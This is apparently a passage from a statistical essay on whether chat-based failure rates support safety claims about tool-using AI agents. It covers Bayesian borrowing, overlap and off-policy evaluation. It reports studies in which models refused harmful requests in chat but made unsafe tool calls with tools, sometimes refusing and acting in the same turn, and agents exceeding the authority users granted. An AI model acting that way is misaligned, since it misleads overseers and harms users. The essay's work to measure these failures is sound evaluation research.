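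Intermediate settings seem useful mainly because they can reveal that $\tau$ is large. If failure rates differ fivefold between coding help and plain chat even after correcting for task mix, an analyst can't defend $\tau = 0.1$ for agents. A small spread in failure rates among supervised products would be less informative about an unsupervised one.

### Automated vehicles in new cities

Insurers face a similar problem when driverless cars enter a city where they have no record. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applies a hierarchical model to it. (An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to drive.) The method extends credibility theory, which actuaries use to combine a customer's own claims record with the average for all customers. In a simple form of Jang's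 model, city $c$ gets the estimate

$$\log\hat\lambda_c = Z_c \log(\text{own rate}) + (1-Z_c)\log(\text{typical rate}), \qquad Z_c = \frac{N_c}{N_c + 1/\tau^2},$$

where $N_c$ is the number of crashes in the city. At $\tau = 1$, two crashes would give a city's own record a weight of two thirds.

Jang analysed 648 crashes of Waymo's driverless cars over an estimated 116 million miles in four US metropolitan areas. Crash rates ranged from 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. The standard deviation of the four log rates is about 0.53, even though the same company's driving system was used in all four areas. Differences in streets, weather and software versions all contribute to that spread. This is not direct evidence about language models, but it makes a $\tau$ of 0.1 between chat and agent use look optimistic.

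Jang's classical credibility calculation gave the cities' own records weights of only 0.12 to 0.46, and Austin, with 74 crashes, had the lowest. The formula above would give Austin a weight of about 0.91, using the city spread of 0.38 from Jang's fuller model. The two weights differ mainly because Jang estimated the variation within each city from its quarters and software versions, instead of assuming that crashes vary only by chance. An AI developer could similarly overweight its own data by counting 20 failures from one faulty model version as 20 independent events.

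The forecasts for new cities were wide. Miami's 95% interval ran from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a factor of about 16 on either side of the median, as in the example at $\tau = 1$. Jang first tried a half-normal prior with a scale of 1 for the spread between cities, which gave intervals covering several orders of magnitude, and then chose a scale of 0.5. Narrower intervals are more useful for setting a price, but that isn't evidence that cities are more alike.

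The medians of these forecasts should also be read with care, because Jang's formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version. The version behind about 99% of the records multiplies the crash rate by roughly six. Boston's median forecast was 1.2 crashes per million miles, while San Francisco, its closest match, had a rate of 7.0. Including the version effect would raise Boston's median to about 7. An analyst would make the same kind of error by applying a chat estimate to a new agent without the model-version effect.

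Jang also tried to relax exchangeability by borrowing more from similar cities. A neural network learned which areas were alike from maps, census data and human crash records. Jang tested the models by predicting each city's crashes from the other three. Full pooling did very badly, with a total log-likelihood of −133 (higher is better), while the ordinary hierarchical model scored −28 and the version with learned similarity scored −30. In simulations where the learned similarities were correct by construction, a test needed about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of detecting their advantage over a simpler measure of similarity. A developer with four or five product settings would probably have too few to learn which of them resemble an unsupervised agent.

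### Hierarchical models in AI evaluations

AI evaluators have begun to use hierarchical models, though mainly within one set of tests rather than between deployments. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents one such framework, from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The paper criticises comparisons that analyse each subject area separately, because results are correlated within and between areas, and ignoring this can lead evaluators to overstate one model's advantage in a particular area.

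Agent tests have the same structure. Repeated runs belong to a task, tasks belong to a domain, and runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together. A hierarchical model accounts for this by estimating the variation at each level. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares several methods and finds that those that ignore the hierarchy give biased estimates. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical Bayesian models gave the most stable results. Their estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount and kind of data than those from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results.

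An analyst could add a level for deployment setting to such a model and estimate chat and agent failure rates together. The model would be easy to fit, but with only two settings the top level would still depend on the assumed prior for $\tau$. The lower levels can estimate how much failure rates vary between kinds of task within agent use. A developer who used that spread in place of the spread between settings would be assuming that access to tools affects failure rates no more than a change of task does.

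### How medical regulators treat borrowing

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted borrowing in some cases. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on the practice, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, which is not legally binding. One example in the guidance is Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection that the FDA approved in 2022. The main analysis of Rebyota's final trial formally included data from an earlier trial of the same treatment.

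The draft's closest parallel to borrowing from chat is using adult data for children. For two diabetes drugs, supporting analyses borrowed adult data after FDA reviewers judged it relevant. The disease progresses differently in children, but the reviewers concluded that its underlying biology is similar. They based that judgement on medical knowledge, not on the size of the adult trials. Similarly, before counting a million chats as relevant to agent use, a developer would need an argument about why the model fails and whether tools change those reasons.

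FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a short summary of the agency's draft guidance, tells companies to specify and justify the prior in advance, including its influence on the results. The agency also asks about the quality and relevance of the old data and whether records for individual patients are available. Cytel, a consultancy, says in its commentary *FDA's Bayesian Guidance* that the draft covers both fixed discounts on old data and dynamic ones that respond to conflict between the old and new data, and leaves the choice to individual cases. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization feared sponsors could see parts of the draft as too burdensome.

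The most disputed requirement in this area is control of the type I error rate, which in a drug trial is the chance of declaring that an ineffective drug works. The corresponding error for an agent is declaring it safe when it is unsafe. Weru and colleagues, citing a 2020 paper by Kopp-Schneider and others, explain that no borrowing method can increase a trial's power, the chance of recognising a drug that works, without also increasing false positives in some circumstances.

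Borrowing from chat data can help a safe agent pass only by also making an unsafe one more likely to pass. Suppose a developer must show that an agent fails in fewer than 100 of every 100,000 tasks and, without borrowing, allows no failures in 3,000 tests. An agent exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time, and a much safer one, which fails in 20 of every 100,000 tasks, passes 55% of the time. If the developer uses a prior from chat data and allows one failure as a result, the safer agent passes 88% of the time, but the agent at the limit passes 20% of the time. The chat record is fixed before testing starts, so it can only change how many failures the developer accepts. If a regulator requires that an agent at the limit pass no more than 5% of the time, the developer must again allow no failures, and the safer agent's pass rate returns to 55%.

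Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, welcome the agency's decision to stop insisting on control of the type I error rate when a trial uses an informative prior. This rate is calculated on the assumption that the drug has no effect, and they argue that it is not a meaningful measure of a design if solid earlier evidence makes that assumption implausible. The argument is convincing for a drug with a good previous trial. It is weaker for a first agent, because it is disputed whether the chat record makes a high agent failure rate implausible, and an analyst who sets $\tau$ at 0.1 largely assumes that it does.

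Gelman and colleagues also worry that sponsors could insert optimistic assumptions by choosing a favourable prior. They propose that every analysis state its prior clearly and let readers assess how much it affects the result. In the example, a developer could report estimates for several values of $\tau$, from 72 per 100,000 at 0.1 to 161 at 1, or calculate the worst result compatible with a few stated beliefs instead of choosing a full prior. If the agent may be released only when the estimate is below 100 per 100,000, the decision changes somewhere between $\tau = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.5$, and neither the chat record nor the pilot can show whether the true $\tau$ is above or below that point.

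## Overlap between chat records and agent tasks

Chat data can support a claim about agents only through chats that resemble the agent's tasks. In importance weighting, a lack of such chats is obvious because a kind of task that never occurs in chat gets an infinite weight. It can be easy to miss in Bayesian borrowing, because an analyst can put a prior on the agent's overall failure rate without asking whether any chat resembled its riskiest tasks.

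### Rare tasks and impossible tasks

Some agent tasks are rare in chat. Their weights are large but finite, and a longer record provides more examples. If one chat in 5,000 concerns moving a company's database to a new server, a million chats contain about 200 examples and five million contain about 1,000. Other agent tasks can't occur in chat because the model can't perform them there. For example, a model without tools can't delete a file, so a longer record would still contain no examples of it doing so.

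Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, draw the same distinction for auditors who have only the logs of an older system. Large weights make the estimate imprecise if that system rarely reached a situation, but if it never did, no number of logs from it can determine what the situation contributes.

Chat records alone can't show whether a missing kind of task is rare in chat or can't occur there. If a million chats contain no example, the rule of three puts that kind's share of chat below about 3 per million, but the share could also be zero. The analyst has to learn from the product's design whether the task could have occurred. Sometimes the distinction hardly matters because the weight is very large even if the task can occur in chat. For example, if such tasks make up 20% of agent use, their weight is at least about 67,000.

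The features that distinguish agent use from text-only chat cause different failures of overlap:

| Feature of agent use | Nearest counterpart in chat | How overlap fails |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Conversations on the same topic | Some topics are rare |
| Session length | Long conversations, with a person writing between replies | Long sessions are rare, and long runs of uninterrupted steps are impossible |
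| Tool outputs | Error messages, files and search results that users paste in | Pasted outputs are rarer, and results of the model's own actions are impossible |
| Permissions | Users who describe the access they have | Impossible, because the model has no access |
| No human between steps | None | Impossible, because each reply waits for a person |

Many chat products can now search the web or run code, so their records contain some tool outputs and short runs of uninterrupted steps. A developer who labels these sessions separately can use them as a small source of evidence about agents.

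People are also involved in much agent use. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that 73% of tool calls on its public API had a human in the loop in some way. New users of Claude Code let it act without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The share of agent use that chat records can't cover therefore seems to grow as users gain experience.

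A person who is present may also read very little. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their work week to read everything their agents wrote. Anthropic uses agents unusually heavily, but the figures show why a covariate that records only "human present" would be too coarse. It would put a chat user who reads every reply in the same category as an employee who glances at the result.

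### How far the tasks coincide

Chat and programmatic use look similar by topic. In the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer product, with traffic on its API in November 2025. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 34% of the conversations and 46% of the API records. Correcting errors in software was the most common task in both, at 6% of conversations and about 10% of API records. Dividing the API share by the chat share gives importance weights of about 1.4 and 1.7, far below the 15 for credential tasks in the running example. API use was somewhat more concentrated, as the ten most common tasks accounted for 32% of API records and 24% of Claude.ai conversations.

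API traffic only roughly approximates agent use, because it also includes simpler uses, such as a program sending one document to be summarised. But the sample of tool calls, which is closer to agent use, gives nearly the same result, with software engineering accounting for almost half of the calls.

The two channels differ more in how people work with the model. In an earlier edition of the index, from September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of business API use as automated, meaning that the model does the task with little input from a person, compared with about 50% of Claude.ai use. Even this difference gives automated chats a weight of only about 1.5, but the category is broad enough to include both a request to translate a paragraph and a program that runs all night.

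In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) compared how much autonomy people gave the model for different types of finished output, on a scale from 1 to 5. It compared Claude Code with a pool of ordinary chats and sessions with Cowork, another of its agent products. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 output types, and the average gap was 0.37 points. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of exchange in the chat and Cowork pool, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

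Matching these sessions by output would show plenty of overlap, even though a person could correct the draft a dozen times in one group and the model worked from one instruction in the other. Including Cowork in the pool probably makes the gap look smaller than it is between pure chat and agent use.

Opus, the most capable class of Claude model in the comparison, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. A developer studying an agent that runs on the strongest model may therefore find that most of the chat record comes from weaker ones. Among sessions served by Sonnet, another Claude model, autonomy still differed by 0.26 points, so the choice of model doesn't explain the whole difference in autonomy.

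Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 interactive uses of Claude Code. A typical session had about four human prompts, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average, sometimes over 100. A typical prompt led to about five actions in sessions with novices and twelve in sessions with experts. The study left out non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity, so its sample lacks the tasks that are least like chat.

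All of these figures come from one company, which used its own models to do the classifying. They suggest that chat records and agent tasks overlap well in what people ask for but poorly in how the work proceeds. How the work proceeds matters more for a safety claim, because many of the failures developers worry about depend on what the model can do before anyone checks its work.

### How more covariates remove overlap

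In the running example, credential tasks have a weight of 15. Suppose the developer also records whether the model could act without asking and whether the task took more than 20 steps, counting each chat reply as a step.

| Credential tasks included | Chat tasks | Share of chat tasks | Share of agent tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20,000 | 2% | 30% | 15 |
| Those with more than 20 steps | 200 | 0.02% | 12% | 600 |
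| Those with more than 20 steps and freedom to act without asking | 0 | 0% | 6% | Infinite |

The overlap looks tolerable only when compared by topic alone. At the usual failure rate for credential tasks, the 200 long chats would contain only 0.4 failures on average, and no chat matches the last row. Leaving length and permissions out of the record means using 20,000 mostly short conversations in place of the missing chats.

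Adding covariates therefore makes the shared-mechanism assumption more believable but overlap less likely. In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) worked out how severe this conflict becomes when comparing treated and untreated patients. The same mathematics applies to agent and chat tasks.

Pool equal numbers of chat and agent tasks, and let $e(x)$ be the probability that a task with covariates $x$ came from agent use. Strict overlap requires some fixed $\eta > 0$ such that

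$$\eta \le e(x) \le 1-\eta \quad \text{for every } x.$$

With $\eta = 1/16$, for example, no importance weight exceeds 15. D'Amour and colleagues show that this bound on individual tasks also limits how much the two populations can differ overall. No classifier can tell the settings apart with an accuracy above $1-\eta$, which is about 94% here. If the covariates are independent, the difference between the two settings' means, averaged across covariates, can be at most about 1.1 standard deviations with ten covariates and 0.11 with a thousand. The limit is looser if the covariates largely repeat one another. A larger sample doesn't relax it, because it applies to the populations themselves.

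Each covariate can add information about whether a task came from chat or agent use, but strict overlap limits the total. As the number of covariates grows, the average new information per covariate must therefore shrink towards zero. A long enough list of covariates that each differ modestly between chat and agent use will exceed the limit.

Carrying results from chat to agents requires only the upper limit on $e(x)$, because chat tasks that agents never receive do no harm. High classifier accuracy is still a useful warning of large weights. If a classifier reaches 99.9% accuracy on an equal mix of chat and agent tasks, the largest weight must be at least 500. A classifier that reads the whole prompt could probably reach that accuracy, since an agent's prompt usually describes its tools.

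D'Amour and colleagues also note that if the settings differ only through a short summary of the covariates, overlap in that summary is enough. A developer might argue that topic, length and permissions capture every relevant difference, and ignore the thousand other numbers in a text embedding. That would help with topic and moderate lengths, but not with permissions, because agents can have permissions that no chat can have.

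A chat failure rate may not even have a clear meaning for such cases. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) mentions a "philosophic difficulty" in imagining someone's outcome under a treatment they could never have received. Similarly, an unattended task of 200 steps would become a different task if it were carried out in a chat window with a person replying after each step.

### Weights multiply along a task

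Even when every individual step of an agent task has a counterpart in chat, whole sequences of steps may not. To see why, write a task as an initial request $x$, followed by outputs $a_t$ from the model and inputs $o_t$ that it receives in return. Let $h_t$ be everything in the model's context at step $t$. The probability of the whole sequence is

$$P(x)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t),$$

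where $\pi$ gives the model's own probabilities. If the same model faces exactly the same context in both settings, $\pi$ cancels from the ratio, and the importance weight is

$$w = \frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}\prod_t \frac{P_T(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)}{P_S(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)}.$$

Each factor is the ratio of the next input's probability in agent use to its probability in chat. The input is a person's message in chat but usually a tool's output in agent use, so in practice many factors are infinite. Suppose, generously, that all are finite and that the settings differ only slightly at each step. For example, one type of input follows 50% of the model's outputs in chat and about 66% in agent use. The weight for a step is then 1.32 or 0.68, and its second moment, the average squared weight under the chat distribution, is about 1.1.

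If the steps are independent, the second moment of the product of their weights is the product of the weights' second moments. The effective sample size is the number of logged tasks divided by the second moment of that product.

| Steps in the task | Second moment of the weight | What a million logged tasks are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 909,000 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 386,000 |
| 50 | 117 | 8,500 |
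| 100 | 13,780 | 73 |
| 200 | 190 million | 0.005 |

Small differences add up in this way because a typical agent task has about 66 of its 100 inputs of the more common type, and only about 900 of a million logged chats would have that many. The weights an analyst observes may also make the overlap look better than it does in the table, because the most extreme weights belong to sequences too rare to appear in a million logs.

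Real steps aren't independent. If the first step determined all the later ones, their factors would equal 1 and the weight would stop growing. The weight could also grow faster than in the table if an early difference led to further differences. The same multiplication applies to covariates, so 100 independent features that differ this much between settings would also make a million chats only as informative as 73.

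### What off-policy evaluation can do about it

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied this problem for decades as off-policy evaluation, which uses logs from an old policy (a rule for choosing actions) to estimate how well a new one would perform. In their setting the policy changes and the environment stays the same, which is the reverse of moving from chat to agent use. The environment's probabilities therefore cancel, and the weight is a product of ratios of action probabilities, $\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $a_t$ is the action and $s_t$ the state at step $t$, $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_0$ is the old one.

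Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) gave the problem its usual name, the curse of horizon, in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*. They explain that the variance of the product can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and that dividing by the sum of the weights generally doesn't prevent this. Cutting the sequences short reduces the variance but often introduces a bias that is hard to control.

One older remedy weights what happens at step $t$ only by the ratios up to step $t$. Liu, Tang and colleagues say this reduces the variance. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, showed that it doesn't always do so for tasks of finite length, and derived conditions under which it does. It can't help with a failure at the last step, because that failure is still weighted by the product of all the ratios.

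As a remedy, Liu, Tang and colleagues propose comparing how often the two policies visit each state, instead of comparing whole sequences. In their example, the states are arranged in a circle. The old policy moves clockwise with probability $\rho$ and otherwise counterclockwise, and the new policy swaps these probabilities. With $\rho = 0.6$, the second moment of the product weight reaches about 5 million after 100 steps. Yet both policies visit every state equally often in the long run, so it is enough to use a single ratio for the current action, which has a second moment of about 1.17 however long the sequence is.

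Usually nobody knows how often the new policy would visit each state. Their method finds the missing ratios from a balance condition, which requires the weight of a state to equal the average weight of the logged steps that led into it, after correcting each step for the change of policy. Logs seldom contain several routes into the same state, so this condition is hard to check one state at a time. The method instead searches for the weights that minimize the largest violation across a large family of tests.

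The method assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and that the old policy visits every state. These assumptions are hard to meet with language models, because a model's context contains the history of its task and almost never repeats exactly. An analyst would have to compress the context into a manageable state and might lose relevant information. The method also estimates an average per step. To estimate a failure rate per task, the analyst must include in the state whether the task has already failed, so that only the first failure counts.

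Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, adapt off-policy evaluation to language models, using graded answers from an old model and ungraded answers from a new one. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities (tokens are the pieces of text a model produces one at a time), so small differences between the models accumulate over tokens as they do over steps. In a simulation with weak overlap, most of the ratios between the two models' probabilities were close to zero, so a doubly robust estimator had almost nothing to correct its predictions with.

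Their alternative represents answers as embeddings and weights the graded ones so that, as a group, they are as close as possible to the new model's answers. It then uses these weights to correct an automatic grader's scores. The method beat the other methods in their tests, but both models answered prompts from the same distribution. It also assumes that the automatic grader makes similar errors on answers with similar embeddings.

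This approach is especially risky for chat and agent use because it always produces weights that sum to one, even for agent tasks with no real counterpart among the chats. For example, the nearest chat to an unattended deletion may be one in which the model suggested a deletion and the user declined, and a reader couldn't tell from the weights that this chat had been used as a substitute.

Another approach uses no weights. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes training a model of the environment on logged agent trajectories and then letting the new agent act in that simulated environment. The simulation can run for any number of steps, but when the agent does something absent from the logs, the simulated response is an extrapolation that can't be checked against them.

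The same multiplication also arises in model training. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the product of token ratios makes training unstable for long outputs, and that a fixed cap on the product is inadequate because the product's range changes with output length. It therefore proposes a cap that depends on length. Such a cap may be acceptable in training, where developers can check whether the model improves, but in a safety estimate it has the same drawback as clipping.

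Li and colleagues accept that logs have gaps and add new trials to fill them. They use the term "audit blind spots" for situations that the new agent would often reach and the old logs barely cover. Their method chooses trials to minimise

$$\Psi(q) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{d_T(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)},$$

where $d_T$ is how often the target agent visits each pair of state and action, and $q$ is how often the combined logs and trials do. This is the second moment of the weights again. It equals 1 when the combined data match the target exactly, and it is infinite if they miss anything that the target does.

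The method also starts each trial where tasks start, because an auditor can't simply place an agent in the middle of a task. The agent has to reach the blind spot through its own actions. After each round, the method updates its model of the environment and redesigns the next trials. It gave more accurate estimates than the logs alone in two simulated environments and on driving logs from Waymo, but none of these tests involved language models.

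The trials must come from the same environment as the logs. This requirement is reasonable for a new version of an existing agent, but much less so for an agent whose only predecessor is a chat product. For such an agent, the new trials are direct agent tests, and the chat logs contribute only where chats and agent tasks overlap.

### What the data allow when a fifth is missing

Return to the invented developer, and ignore the multiplication of weights. Suppose that a fifth of the agent's tasks of every kind run unattended with permission to act, and so have no counterpart in chat. For the other four fifths, suppose that the chat failure rates hold exactly. Those tasks fail at the reweighted rate of 66.5 per 100,000. If $r$ is the unknown rate in the missing fifth, the agent's overall rate is

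$$R_T = 0.8 \times 66.5 + 0.2\,r = 53.2 + 0.2\,r.$$

The chat record contains no information about $r$, so this failure rate could be anything from 0 to 100,000 per 100,000. The data alone therefore allow an overall rate from 53.2 to about 20,053 per 100,000. With a larger chat record, we could estimate the 53.2 more precisely, but the range would be just as wide.

For the developer to claim an overall rate below 100 per 100,000, the missing tasks must fail fewer than 234 times per 100,000, which is about 3.5 times the rate for the other tasks. That may well be true, but the evidence has to come from outside the chat record.

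Even if only one agent task in a thousand had no counterpart in chat, the upper limit would still be about 166 per 100,000. To guarantee a rate below 100 per 100,000 without any assumption about $r$, the uncovered share would have to be under about one task in 3,000. For rare failures, the uncovered share therefore has to be about as small as the failure rate in question.

The range also depends on which tasks are missing. If the missing fifth consisted entirely of credential tasks, the covered tasks would contribute only 26.5 expected failures per 100,000, because most of the expected failures would be in the missing tasks. The lower end of the range would look better, but this should worry the developer because the chat records would not cover the riskiest tasks.

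### Narrowing the claim or filling the gap

Epidemiologists face the same problem when a trial excludes some of the patients a clinic must treat. *Transportability without positivity* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) compares the options using data from a trial of text messages about testing for sexually transmitted infections. One message offered a self-sampling kit, and the other directed people to a walk-in clinic. The researchers removed the women from the trial data and tried to estimate the effect of offering the kit in a simulated clinic where 57% of the patients were women. Among the men, 53% of those offered the kit took a test within six weeks, compared with 21% of the others.

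If we ignore age, that 32-point difference means the effect across the whole clinic could be anywhere from −44 to +71 percentage points, because the men's data don't limit the effect among women.

An analyst can restrict the claim to the region with overlap. The clinic would estimate the effect among men only, and the agent's developer would claim a failure rate of 66.5 per 100,000 only on tasks that have a chat counterpart. This requires no assumption about the missing tasks, but the analyst no longer answers the original question. Zivich and colleagues object that the clinic still has to decide what to offer women, since "avoidance of a decision is still a decision". Similarly, a developer who releases the whole agent based on the narrower claim has made a decision about the fifth of tasks that have no chat counterpart.

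The restriction is more useful if the developer also applies it to the product, for instance by making the agent ask before it acts. This makes the agent less useful, and the controls have to work very well. If one in a hundred of the excluded tasks still got through, the upper limit would be about 316 per 100,000.

Zivich and colleagues also consider dropping the covariate that lacks overlap. In the clinic, this means adjusting only for age and assuming that the messages' effect doesn't differ between men and women. For the agent, it means weighting by topic and ignoring permissions, which gives 66.5 per 100,000 for all tasks. This is the easiest option, but it assumes that the difference that prompted the concern has no effect. Any reason an analyst had for recording permissions still applies even though chat lacks examples.

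Their own proposal uses the data where they exist and a simulation model for the rest. In the clinic example, a statistical model fitted to the men predicts who takes a test, and extra terms adjust its predictions for women. The analyst uses sources outside the trial, such as other studies or a panel of experts, to set a range of plausible values for these terms. A computer then draws values from that range many times and recalculates the answer for each draw.

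A version for the agent could take the form

$$\log r(k,u) = \log r_S(k) + \beta u,$$

where $r_S(k)$ is the chat failure rate for tasks of kind $k$, and $u$ is 1 if the agent acts unattended and 0 otherwise. Suppose that laboratory tests and incident reports suggest that unattended action triples the failure rate, with a 95% range from no change to a ninefold increase. The missing fifth would then fail about 200 times per 100,000, and the overall rate would be about 93, with a range from 66.5 to 173 before sampling error. All of the narrowing from 20,053 to 173 comes from the assumed range for $\beta$.

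Zivich and colleagues argue that this assumption is no stronger than the alternatives. Applying the estimate for men to everyone, or dropping the covariate, amounts to using a simulation model with its extra terms set to exactly zero. Similarly, a developer who reports 66.5 for the whole agent assumes with certainty that $\beta = 0$.

The main difficulty is finding credible outside information in the right form. The formula requires the effect of unattended action within each kind of task, but published studies often report an average over a different mix of tasks. Zivich and colleagues offer a weighted version of their method that accepts averages, provided the population behind them resembles the target. Session length is a further difficulty because it is continuous, and chat coverage may fade out at some point along the scale. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous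 covariate* (2023) extends the method to continuous variables, using a statistical model where there is overlap and a simulation model beyond it. The simulation must then be accurate for sessions longer than any recorded chat.

In the clinic example, neither restriction recovered the right answer, but the combined approach did when its simulation model was well chosen. That model took its extra terms from the full trial, including the women whom the researchers had removed. The example shows that the method works when the outside information is accurate, but not how often people will have such information. A developer whose agent has never run unattended has no withheld data to consult.

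## Whether a model behaves the same when it can act

Where chat records and agent tasks do overlap, carrying a failure rate from one to the other still assumes that the model fails equally often in both. The most direct test is a matched-prompt experiment, which gives a model the same request with and without tools. Write $r_{\text{off}}(x)$ and $r_{\text{on}}(x)$ for the failure rates on request $x$ without and with tools. As far as tools are concerned, the two settings share a mechanism if

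$$r_{\text{on}}(x) = r_{\text{off}}(x) \quad \text{for every request } x.$$

A model can have the same average failure rate with and without tools even if tools change which requests it fails on. Suppose that, of 1,000 test requests, 100 fail only with tools and another 100 fail only without them. The overall rates are the same, but a deployed agent might mostly receive requests that fail only with tools. Models also answer somewhat randomly, so two runs of the same request can differ even if tools have no effect. A good experiment therefore runs each request several times with tools and several times without, then compares failure rates for each kind of request.

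### Refusing a request and staying within permission

Both versions of the experiment must also count the same event. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that safety tests designed for chat count the wrong event for agents. In chat, they say, the harm is in the text, so a model can prevent it by refusing to write it. For agents, they say, an action is harmful because of how it relates to what the user allowed. An action $a$ exceeds the user's permission when $\text{auth}(a) \nsubseteq A$, where $\text{auth}(a)$ is the authority the action uses and $A$ is the authority the user granted.

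Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy one folder. The agent could use a tool that can access only that folder or one that can access the whole account. Either way it completes the task without refusing, so a test that records only refusal and compliance scores both runs the same. Li and Zhao would record whether the agent did the task, whether it stayed within its authority and whether it ignored instructions planted by outsiders. They cite a study of ordinary requests, with no attacker, in which agents used no more authority than they needed from start to finish in under 15% of cases.

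This distinction matters because the running example counts irreversible steps that nobody asked for, which exceed the agent's authority, while most of the experiments below measure how often a model complies with a harmful request. A model could refuse every harmful request and still delete the wrong files during a harmless one, so these experiments provide only indirect evidence about whether the example's 200 failures per 100,000 credential tasks would become 400.

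Li and Zhao also claim that training can't make a model's actions safe, because the limits of its authority don't appear in what it reads. That seems too strong. An operator can state some of those limits in the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, and several of the experiments below show that such instructions change what models do. Their case for also checking each action outside the model doesn't depend on this claim.

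### Requests refused in chat and carried out with tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared chat and tool use directly in five open-weight models. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half benign. The prompts form matched triplets, with each request presented as plain chat, with tools, and with the same tools plus adversarial pressure in the wording. This gives 384 harmful triplets per model.

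With tools on, 20 fixed rules were used to classify calls as unsafe, for example because a call requested protected data or left out a required approval. The rules also fired on 1.4% to 3.4% of benign runs, depending on the model, which is a rough estimate of their false-alarm rate. In chat, another language model judged whether the response was a refusal.

Their main measure is the share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call when the model had tools. If $\mathcal{T}_R$ is the set of triplets with a chat refusal, the measure is

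$$\Delta = \frac{\text{number of triplets in } \mathcal{T}_R \text{ with an unsafe call}}{\text{number of triplets in } \mathcal{T}_R}.$$

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call with tools and pressure | $\Delta$ with tools | $\Delta$ with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 68% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 45% | 29% | 35% |
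| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 29% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 15% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 14% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of harmful requests in chat, but Qwen's $\Delta$ was more than twice as high, so a developer comparing only their chat refusals would have missed this difference. Adversarial pressure added much less than the gap already present without it. In some runs, the model wrote a clear refusal and made the forbidden call in the same turn.

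The measure is one-sided because it leaves out requests that a model answered in chat but did not act on with tools. The reported rates imply that Qwen refused about 150 requests in chat but made an unsafe call when it had tools, and that it answered about 36 in chat but made no unsafe call when it had tools. For Command R, the corresponding numbers are about 25 and 110. Three of the five models made unsafe calls less often than they failed to refuse in chat.

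Tools did not necessarily make those three models safer. Answering a request in text and making an unsafe call are different events, and a model may avoid unsafe calls because it seldom uses tools. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama. If an update made Command R use tools more often, its unsafe calls could increase sharply even if its chat refusals didn't change.

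Some disagreement between the two versions would also occur by chance. If a model refused each harmful request with probability 75%, independently each time, a second run would reverse a quarter of its refusals even without tools. Real models are more consistent than that on many requests, but $\Delta$ is hard to interpret without knowing how often a reworded chat prompt reverses a refusal.

The wording is a particular problem because the chat prompts did not mention tools, while the prompts in the tool versions named the ones to use. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't attribute the remaining failures to tool access specifically.

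The agents were also very simple. Each model could answer in text or call a tool, with no planning or memory, and nothing executed the calls. The results therefore describe the decision to make a call, not behavior over a long task in which an agent sees the effects of its earlier actions. Llama's figures need extra caution because its unsafe rate is 29% in the main comparison but between 45% and 61% in the baselines for the paper's later experiments.

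The system prompt changed the results as much as the choice of model did in some cases. The table gives $\Delta$ without adversarial pressure.

| Model | Neutral system prompt | With safety reminders | With encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Command R 7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |

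Safety reminders lowered $\Delta$ for every model, by a factor of about eight for Gemma but only slightly for Mistral. Encouraging tool use raised $\Delta$ for Mistral and Command R and lowered it for the other three models.

### Words and actions within one run

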